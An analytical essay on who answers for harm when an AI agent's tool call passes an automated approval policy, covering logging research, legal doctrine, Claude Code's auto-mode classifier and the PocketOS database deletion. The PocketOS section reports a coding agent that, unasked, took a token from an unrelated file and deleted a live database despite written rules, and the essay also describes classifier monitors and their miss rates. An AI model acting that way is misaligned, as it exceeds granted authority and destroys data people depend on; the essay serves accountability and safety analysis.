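# Who is responsible when an AI agent's action passed an automated approval policy

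## The people and records behind an automatically approved action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software as well as producing text. It takes each action through a tool call, which is a single request to another program, such as a request to delete a file or send a payment. Some organisations have a person confirm every call. Others use an automated approval policy, under which software alone decides whether a call may go ahead. The software may be a classifier, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, or it may apply written rules. An allow rule approves every call of a given kind in advance.

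When an automatically approved action harms someone, many people have had a part in it, but nobody decided on that particular action. Who should answer for it is partly a factual question, which records of the agent's actions can help answer, and partly a moral and legal one, where records help much less.

### One call, from request to deletion

A hypothetical letting company manages a few hundred rented flats and uses an AI agent to book repairs and look after the repair files. The company is the deployer because it put the agent to work and gave it access. The company's shared storage is nearly full, so a maintenance coordinator types a request to clear out old repair photos.

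The agent turns the request into a proposed tool call. It selects a clean-up tool that an outside software firm publishes for agents and fills in the arguments, the values that determine what the call will do. For the folder argument, it enters the whole shared folder instead of the one with the photos. That choice would do little harm if the tool only moved unused files to an archive, as described. The two companies behind this step are the model developer, which trained the AI model, and the agent developer, which built the maintenance product around it.

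The next step is the policy check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check, a program called Aegis that the same group built. Aegis intercepts each call, extracts the text of its arguments, evaluates the rules and returns "allow", "block" or "pending", where "pending" sends the call to a human reviewer. In tests it stopped all 48 attacks prepared by the researchers and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A check of this kind catches calls that look dangerous, but the clean-up call does not look dangerous. The letting company's rule allows every call to a tool registered as non-destructive. An engineer at the company (the policy author) wrote the rule, and the operations manager (the approver) signed it off. The software firm (the tool registrant) registered its own product as non-destructive, so the rule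 allows the call.

The tool needs both approval and a credential to access the files. The credential here is an access token, which the storage service accepts as proof of permission. The company's IT administrator had issued the agent a token that let it read, write and delete anywhere in the shared storage, because a narrower one would have taken longer to set up.

The tool deletes files instead of archiving them. The storage host receives valid commands with a valid token and carries them out. Tenants lose passport scans and bank statements they had submitted for tenancy checks. The company loses leases, invoices and accounts, so it is a victim as well as the deployer. It can seek a remedy under its contracts with its suppliers, but the tenants' only contract in the chain is with the company.

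The Law Commission reviews the law of England and Wales. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) names the usual parties to an AI system: those who prepare the data, train the model, build software around it, sell the system and use it. The paper's list does not include the person who writes an approval rule or the publisher of a tool that the agent starts using during a task. In the letting company's case, those two did as much as anyone to allow the deletion.

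### What a good record of the call holds

A provenance record is a stored account of an action's origin. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action: the call the model proposed; the rules that evaluated it, with their verdicts and the policy version; any human approval; the command that actually ran; its effects; the documents and earlier outputs the agent drew on; the versions of the agent and tool code; and, where one agent works for another, who delegated what. They deliberately leave out the model's chain of thought, partly because it varies between model versions and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes a similar list but adds the permission scope. It also proposes giving an affected person, such as a tenant, a restricted view showing the action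 that concerned them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy.

Neither list asks for the names of the people who wrote and adopted the rule. An investigator could work back to them from the policy version, provided that the company kept a history of changes. Since no person looked at the clean-up call, those names matter more than usual, and a good record of it would hold them, together with the tool's registration as it stood that day:

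| Field | Entry for the clean-up call | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Coordinator's account and wording, 09:14 | Who set the task, in what words | What the coordinator meant by "old" |
| Chain of authority | Company, coordinator, agent, tool, with the limits at each step | On whose behalf the tool acted | Whether the company should have delegated so much |
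| Versions | Agent, model and tool code | Which products took part | Whether their makers took care |
| Proposed call | Clean-up tool, whole shared folder | What the agent asked for before the check | Why the model produced that folder |
| Policy decision | "Allow", version 3 of the rule | That the rule covered the call | Whether the rule was reasonable |
| History of the rule | Engineer, manager, dates | Who wrote it and who adopted it | What they understood, and whether either had a duty to test the tool |
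| Human approval | None | That the system logged no approval | Whether somebody ought to have looked |
| Tool registration | "Non-destructive", publisher, date | What the registrant declared | Whether the registrant knew better |
| Credential | Token to read, write and delete everywhere | What the tool had the power to do | Whether the job called for that power |
| Execution and effects | Delete commands, list of lost files, 09:15 | What ran and what disappeared | Who should bear the loss |

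Timestamps and a shared identifier tie the entries together, so that an investigator can put the steps in order.

The chain of authority is the hardest entry to get right. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for a record of the person or organisation at the start of the chain, every intermediary, and each point where permissions were narrowed. A record of the last actor alone cannot show under whose authority the action took place. Existing tools tend to record little more than that. For example, Nian and colleagues report that Aegis captured the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain of delegation above them.

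Draft standards require less. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. One of its working groups has since replaced it with its own draft. According to a summary by API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, the required audit fields include the agent's identifier, the party it acts for, the resource and the decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the minimum fields in the newer draft cover the action requested but not the arguments that set its effect. A company could meet that minimum by recording that the agent called the clean-up tool, without naming the folder.

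Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant step in a log lacks a field needed to check an action against a machine-checkable rule, the verdict on whether the action complied is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. Suppose the letting company also had a rule that no call may touch tenants' files without a person's approval. If the log didn't record the folder, no auditor could tell from it whether the clean-up call broke that rule. An empty approval field raises a similar doubt, because the approval may not have happened or the software may not have logged it.

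The source of each entry also matters. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation under a user's account, but the firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorization server, which has no record of any for this email. The log entry shows only that the agent's interface recorded a confirmation.

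Cryptography does not solve the problem of missing entries. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the chain, but an event that was never logged leaves it intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not aim for completeness. Zhao proves that no one can tell from such a log alone whether every action had permission. The same log could result from a history in which every action had permission and from one in which the agent took one more action without permission and left it out. Anyone who reads only that log must reach the same verdict on both histories, and either definite verdict would be wrong for one of them. Investigators therefore need a second record from a writer that the agent and its operators do not control. In the letting company's case, an investigator can compare the storage host's log of deletions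 with the tool's report that it archived the files.

Suppose the letting company's record is complete and genuine, and an auditor correctly finds that the call complied with the allow rule. That finding doesn't help the tenants, because the problem is the rule itself. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for building regulatory duties into the software that runs an agent, concedes that a rule which misses a class of harmful actions yields a system "auditable against the wrong specification". Besanson leaves it to institutions to decide whether the rules are right. Zhao likewise holds that the records can't establish what an approver understood or who bears legal responsibility.

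The engineer's reliance on the "non-destructive" label was sensible if the registry tested every tool before accepting the label, but careless if publishers write their own labels and every engineer in the trade knows it. The record of the call is identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the registry's terms and the practice of comparable companies.

### Cause, duty, blame and liability

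Nian and colleagues say a record should support "responsibility attribution," by which they mean tracing an outcome to a component or a chain of components. This is responsibility in the sense of cause, which is only part of what the word ordinarily means.

In the simplest sense, a person causes a harm if it would not have happened without something they did. By that test, almost everybody in the letting company's story caused the deletion, including the coordinator who asked for some tidying up.

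Fewer parties are responsible for the harm if responsibility requires a duty to prevent it. The storage host's machines erased the files, but a host has no obvious duty to question a valid command from its customer. The manager took no action that day, but still had a duty if the job included making sure that somebody tested a tool before the company trusted it.

Blame depends on what a person knew and was free to do. An engineer who wrote the approval rule under orders, after objecting in writing, deserves less blame than one who wrote it without giving it any thought, even though both played the same causal role.

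Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it does not always coincide with blame. The letting company might owe its tenants money even if every employee behaved sensibly. A registrant might deserve blame for a careless label but owe the tenants nothing if a court held that it had no legal duty to them.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about the modern state, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what each one caused and how far each acted voluntarily. He thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or blaming the organisation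 as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility.

Thompson (2014) returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, using more recent disasters. A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible often ends there. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to stopping there.

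On Thompson's account, a person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Depending on how an investigator applies these conditions, they can cover more people than one might expect. Perhaps nobody caused an entire oil spill, but somebody failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Ignorance may not excuse an official either, because some faults are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them without foreseeing the particular case. The engineer and the manager could hardly have known that this tool deleted files. It is fairer to ask whether they should have allowed for wrong labels in general, and they would find that harder to answer.

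The blame assigned to individuals may not account for all of the harm. Thompson accepts this and proposes that organisations name overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and change it where necessary. Investigators must still establish who did what, or nobody will know which job to redesign. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 2001 attacks, which declined to blame individuals and wrote instead that "information was not shared". Someone trying to fix the fault could not learn from this wording who had failed to share the information.

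At the letting company, an overseer would be a named person who reviews the allow rules and the tools they cover. This seems a good idea, provided the overseer has the independence and information that Thompson says the job requires. An overseer with no time to test tools would be little more than a convenient person to blame. The letting company can also appoint overseers only for itself. It has no say over how the registrant describes its tools or how the model developer trains its model, whereas in Thompson's government cases a state could investigate everyone concerned.

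Agents, rather than people, may also make some of the decisions behind an action. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on an agent that divides one task among thousands of subagents, after which no person can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. It also recounts the case of MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written code instructing it to say so. By contrast, an automated approval policy provides a helpful record, written by somebody in advance, of what the agent was free to do.

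### The legal terms, and why the agent cannot be the defendant

Negligence is the main legal claim for a victim who has no contract with the person at fault. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm. The Law Commission notes that even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and that nobody needs to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. This is close to Thompson's view of ignorance.

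Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for a wrong that another commits. An employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer is not personally at fault. If the engineer wrote the rule negligently, the tenants could sue the letting company on this ground.

Strict liability means liability without proof of fault. Product liability makes a producer, and sometimes an importer or supplier, responsible for harm caused by a defective product. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes this liability strict. Legal systems differ on whether software alone counts as a product.

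The law of agency uses "agent" in an older sense, to mean someone who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. What the agent does with authority binds the principal. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised its conduct, and suggests that settings and permission toggles could be evidence that it did. An allow rule is a good example of such a setting. Authority may also arise when an outsider reasonably relies on an appearance of authority that the principal created, or when the principal later knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act.

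The software itself cannot be sued, because an AI system has no legal personality, the status that allows a person or a company to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It also has no money to pay damages. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of a July 2026 statement on English law, that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does because it is not a legal person. The tenants would have to find a human being who was careless, or show that the company itself was.

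Legislatures could give AI systems legal personality. Companies already have it, and the Law Commission mentions temples in India and a river in New Zealand that have been given a form of it. Making an AI system liable might close gaps in which no one is responsible for a harm. It might also protect developers from liability, and someone would have to fund the system so that it could pay a judgment. Courts would still need a standard of care, and the Law Commission doubts whether a reasonable human professional is the right comparison for a system that is more skilled in some respects and less skilled in others.

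By contrast, California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the letting company's case arose in California, neither the company nor the agent's developer could use that defence, but each could still blame the other or the firm that described its tool as non-destructive.

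## Claude Code's auto mode: approval by a vendor's classifier

The letting company's own engineer wrote the rule it used as its approval policy, whereas Claude Code's default policy comes mostly from its vendor, Anthropic. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's riskier tool calls before they run. Anthropic supplies this model and most of its instructions. In the older Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

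### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, every call goes through a fixed sequence of checks, starting with written rules. Allow rules approve a matching call, deny rules block it, and ask rules send it to the user. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are so broad they would let almost anything through, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. One example is a rule that approves every command that starts the Python interpreter, because a Python program can do nearly anything the user can. Narrow allow rules, such as one for a project's test command, stay in force, and calls that match them generally don't reach the classifier.

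Claude Code then approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's written instructions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company left these out so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision.

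The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose. A soft denial blocks destructive actions, such as mass deletion in cloud storage, unless a written exception or a specific request from the user allows them. The request must name the action, so asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Neither an exception nor a request can override a hard denial. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

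When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. An unattended run usually has nobody to prompt, so the blocked action does not execute and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

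The classifier can compare what a user asked for with what a call would do, which a fixed rule cannot. Anthropic gives an internal example in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it. A classifier might also have caught the mismatch in the letting company's clean-up call, where the coordinator asked about old repair photos but the call named the whole shared folder. However, if the company had also written an allow rule naming the clean-up tool, the call would have run without reaching the classifier.

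### From research preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which the programmer Simon Willison linked to on 24 March 2026. Anthropic warned at the time that the classifier might still allow some risky actions, for example where the user's intent was ambiguous. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Customers who were on Enterprise plans or used Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

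That exception for business customers lasted about six weeks. In its release notes for 28 September, Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan and provider, unless somebody had configured another mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, reports the same default for the version checked on 12 November.

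Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in Manual mode. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode, and because there is no user to ask, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless somebody has arranged for its approval in advance.

### How people and the classifier compared

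Anthropic based the change partly on a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

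Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. These counts imply that both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

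This decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who face a long run of mostly harmless prompts stop reading them. There are signs of it in ordinary use too, where users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone would be weak evidence, because most of the prompts probably concern safe commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do seem to object when they have one substantial thing to consider.

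Many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters with nearly the same effect. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks. Without the classifier, these users' commands would often have run unchecked.

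Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

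All these figures come from the vendor's own announcement, which also promotes auto mode by claiming that its business users ship about 25% more code changes. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer working on a live database may well read more carefully than they did. In the comparison of real sessions, people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use. The grading model may also have made some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

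The gap between 143 and 937 is too wide for these doubts to reverse the result for routine prompts, but it is much weaker evidence about an expert carefully reviewing a single important change.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately harder than normal use, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier misses an ordinary mistake.

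Anthropic also published error rates for the original March version, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. Anthropic has since changed the underlying model and the rules, so these rates are out of date. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent, treating a vague request to tidy something up as permission for a drastic step. An investigator asking who authorised a harmful action would also have to determine whether the user had consented to it.

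### Who wrote the policy?

Suppose the classifier approves a call that destroys a customer's data. Anthropic wrote the classifier's fixed instructions and its default lists. An administrator may have added entries for the whole organisation, and the user may have added more in a personal settings file. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, Claude Code combines them all:

| Part of the policy | Who can write it | Effect on a call | What can override it |
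|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide deny rule | Administrator | Blocks the call before the classifier receives it | Nothing, according to Anthropic |
| Narrow allow rule | Administrator or user | Usually approves the call before the classifier receives it | A setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier |
| Hard denial | Anthropic, administrator or user | Makes the classifier block the call | Nothing while the rule is in force |
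| Soft denial | Anthropic, administrator or user | Makes the classifier block the call by default | A written exception or a specific request |
| Exception for the classifier | Anthropic, administrator or user | Lifts a soft denial | A hard denial |
| Message during the session | User | Permits or forbids a particular action | A hard denial, if the message gives permission |

When the policy combines rules from both people, a developer's personal exception can override an administrator's soft denial, such as one against changes to a shared database. Anthropic warns administrators about this and tells them to use a deny rule for anything that must never happen. An administrator who read the warning and still relied on a soft denial could hardly blame the developer alone.

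The policy can also change without any action by the customer, because customers who keep the built-in lists receive Anthropic's revisions with new releases. A customer can replace a whole list, but Anthropic advises this only for those who intend to "take full ownership of the list". This wording in a technical guide suggests that Anthropic is otherwise responsible for maintaining the list, but it is not a promise to pay for the list's mistakes.

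A setup command makes Claude Code draft part of its own approval policy, including the entries that describe which systems an organisation trusts and occasionally rules as well. The user must accept or discard the whole draft but can edit it afterwards. Someone who accepts it after a quick glance has adopted a policy that the agent wrote, and may have given it no more thought than the testers gave their prompts. The classifier also reads the project's instruction file, so anyone who can edit that file has some influence over what gets approved.

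A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask who wrote the part of the policy that let the action through. If a user's allow rule approved the call before it reached the classifier, that was the user. If an administrator's exception lifted a soft denial, it was the administrator. If the classifier misread a vague request under the default rules, the customer only chose to keep the defaults, so Anthropic is the most responsible, at least morally.

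To find that entry, an investigator needs to know which step approved the call, and which settings and version of the classifier applied. Claude Code has a screen for reviewing denials, and in most sessions the reason given for a block includes the rule the classifier matched, but the harm comes from approvals. Since 17 September, Claude Code's telemetry has been able to record which sources of organisation-wide settings were in force. A command prints the rules in effect, so an administrator could keep dated copies. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from writing to its own session transcripts. If a company's log shows only that a call ran in auto mode, an investigator can't tell from it whether the user's rule or the classifier's mistake let the call through.

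### Who answers under Anthropic's terms

The contracts assign responsibility largely without regard to who wrote which rule. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for judging where human review is appropriate before using an output. Anthropic provides the service "as is". It excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and caps its other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. As far as the law permits, these limits apply even to negligence and strict product liability. Anthropic agrees to defend customers against some intellectual property claims by third parties, but not against other third-party claims.

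Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective 8 October 2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", a term that covers what the service does on the user's behalf, such as operating other software. The user agrees not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, and to compensate Anthropic for claims arising from the user's use of the service. Anthropic's own liability is capped at $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater.

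Auto mode is hard to reconcile with the duty to confirm actions, since its purpose is to let actions run without the user confirming each one. The user can check afterwards, but that is little help if the action was a deletion.

Other vendors' consumer terms are similar. Loyal Agents, a project that calls for vendors to accept duties of loyalty and care, surveyed four consumer products, including Claude and ChatGPT. It classified all four as implicitly leaving the risk with the user, and found that paying for a higher tier made no material difference.

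If the letting company had been using Claude Code, the cap in its contract would not have limited a claim by the tenants against Anthropic, because the tenants never agreed to that contract. The company might still have had to bear the cost of such a claim, since commercial customers must cover claims related to their inputs, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or violation of the law. It is debatable whether a claim over a deletion that began with a typed request is related to an input.

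Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This shifts some responsibility to users, since someone who has read the advice and still lets the agent alter a live database unattended cannot easily plead ignorance. But a person can review a step only if the agent stops there, and relying on the classifier to stop it would defeat the purpose of the review, so somebody has to write an ask rule beforehand. Ask rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic notes that the same operation can be written in a form the rule does not match. Anthropic's own study also gives reason to doubt reviews that consist of clicking through prompts. Administrators therefore bear the most responsibility for following the advice, because they have the time to decide which systems need a person's approval and the means to enforce it. A developer who simply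 opened a session in the default mode deserves less blame.

Bypass mode transfers responsibility to the user more clearly than auto mode does. The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code prompts them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, and it stores their acceptance in a settings file. When auto mode first starts by default, Claude Code only shows a notice with a link to the documentation. Many auto mode users' settings would therefore lack the record of a deliberate choice that an investigator could find in a bypass user's settings.

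### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving complex automated systems and the press coverage of them. The accidents include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

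The user in Manual mode fits this description well. After an accident, the log records that a named person approved the command, but not that it was the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. By that point, only about one tester in twenty was still catching dangerous commands. Blaming the user would also divert attention from whoever designed a product that requires so many decisions.

Auto mode removes that click, but it is still tempting to blame whoever is nearest. The terms point to the account holder, and the advice about high-stakes changes points to whoever should have reviewed them. The fallback to manual approval may be worse still, because a user who may have been away for an hour has to decide on an action that the classifier has just refused. Such prompts are rare, so users may read them properly, but they will know less about what led up to them. If the action then causes harm, the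 log will again show a person's approval.

Anthropic has handled one kind of prompt better. When the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, a user at the terminal normally has two minutes to respond before Claude Code denies the command. A user who doesn't respond in time loses a little progress instead of their files, and the log contains no approval that anyone could hold against them.

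Moving responsibility to an administrator can be fair. Elish is concerned about people being blamed for things outside their control, and an administrator can switch auto mode off, add hard denials and require prompts for particular commands. Anthropic has even more control, because it builds the classifier and writes the defaults. Auto mode removes the crumple zone around the individual prompt, and it need not create a new one if blame is assigned according to control. Anthropic's terms, however, mostly assign responsibility to the account holder.

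### Does the better check become the standard of care?

A check that outperforms people by this much could change what counts as reasonable care in a negligence case. A company that kept Manual mode and then had an accident might have to explain why it turned down the better check. Some American bank customers similarly bear the loss from a fraud after declining a stricter security procedure. The argument would be stronger against a company whose developers routinely used bypass mode.

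Switching on auto mode may not be enough. Anthropic compared the classifier with people who were clicking through prompts, and a court could well expect more care from a company with a live database to protect. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It has since improved the classifier, but still warns that auto mode does not replace review on sensitive operations.

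Adding routine approval prompts on top of the classifier would not help much either. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the study, and the testers caught only 6 of those. The damage from the other 110 would have depended on what each command could reach. Reasonable care would then mean giving the agent narrow credentials, keeping backups out of its reach, setting firm deny rules, and reserving human review for the few changes that deserve it.

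The study could also count against Anthropic. The company has published evidence that people miss about six out of seven dangerous commands in routine prompts, so it would struggle to argue that a customer's click in Manual mode was a serious safeguard. Organisations with the HIPAA configuration, which may be handling patients' records, still start in Manual mode.

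## PocketOS: a valid token and a deleted database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is a separate product from Claude Code, so the auto mode classifier was not involved. The only known automated check on the deletion was at Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data. Railway's software approved the request because it carried a valid token.

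### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the company's side the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway commands. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers depended on. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds.

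Abdelwahab gave Railway's account the following Tuesday in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post reproduces the same request, so the two sides agree about what ran.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of these customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, gives the outage as 30 hours. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, which was written 30 hours after the deletion. By then the rental firms were working again with gaps in their data.

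Railway restored the missing data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that it did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane. But Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and that Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. If both accounts are right, PocketOS went without its data for about two days although Railway needed only half an hour to restore it, and much of the harm came from slow customer support.

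The two sides also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they were gone because Railway kept them in the same volume as the database. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard where customers manage their services, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The post does not specify which copy the recovered data came from.

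Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" was granted a token with full permissions and called a "legacy endpoint", meaning an old route into Railway's system. Both descriptions are a little generous to Railway. According to both companies' written accounts, the agent found the token rather than being given it. The endpoint was also in current use, since Abdelwahab describes it as the way the API had always worked.

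### What the token allowed

A service that receives a request normally checks whether the token is genuine and whether its scope covers the request. A token's scope is the resources it gives access to and the operations it allows on them. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for its services, so a scope covering only domains would have been enough.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no such limits and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. An account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token to one team's area, and a project token to one project, which can be narrowed to a single environment. OAuth lets a user grant an outside app particular permissions. PocketOS's token had account-level access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating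 tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

Crane was wrong that tokens had no scopes, but he had a point that they didn't restrict operations. Abdelwahab describes the first three kinds as differing in where a token works, and nothing suggests that they limit what it can do there. A token confined to staging should have kept the agent away from production. However, a token for managing the live site's domains would have needed access to production, where it could presumably have deleted the volume too.

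### Written instructions and access rights

Crane says that PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration, and Cursor gives the model further instructions. The fragments that Crane published include a ban on guessing and a ban on destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the second rule did not strictly cover deleting a storage volume. But nobody had requested the deletion, and it was clearly the kind of action the rule was meant to prevent.

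No software compared these instructions with Railway's access rule. The instructions were text in the model's input, which changes how likely each output is but guarantees nothing, and Railway's servers never received them. Railway checked only whether the token covered the request, and an account token covered everything. In effect, Railway had written a rule allowing every command from anyone holding such a token. PocketOS adopted that rule when it created the token, apparently without realising it.

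Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access, and that access usually determines how much damage is possible. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, called prompting an administrative control (such as a warning sign) rather than an engineering control (such as a guard over a blade).

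### What each party controlled and knew

**PocketOS** controlled where it kept its token and its backups. Storing the token out of the agent's reach would have stopped this request, and a recent backup with another provider would have saved most of the data. Crane says the company had no idea what the token could do. Some Hacker News commenters answered that customers should not assume a token has limits they never set. Others replied that nobody tests a token against hundreds of commands, so customers have to trust vendors to explain what each token allows.

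That reply is a fair defence over the token but not over the backups, because Railway had warned about them in its documentation. Crane's customers could not operate without this data, so he should have checked where the backups were stored. In his post, he proposes five changes, all for vendors to make, and does not mention changing how PocketOS stores its own tokens.

According to ICAEW, an accountancy body, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. Blaming him for failing to step in within nine seconds would make him what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The backups are a fairer reason to blame him, since he could have arranged better ones at any time.

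**Cursor** controlled the step between the model's output and the request, because its software runs the agent's commands. It could have stopped the agent from reading stored tokens, or held any deletion outside the project until a person approved it. According to Cursor's documentation, as quoted by Crane, "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands that might destroy production environments. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. If that report is correct, Cursor knew its restrictions could fail.

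Crane did not publish the settings that would show whether Cursor's guardrails failed here. If PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without asking, or had an allow rule for the program that sent the request, Cursor did what its customer had configured. If a guardrail was on and missed the command, Cursor bears much more of the responsibility. One Hacker News commenter recalled Crane writing that the agent was in Plan Mode but doubted that this was true, and Crane's long post does not claim it.

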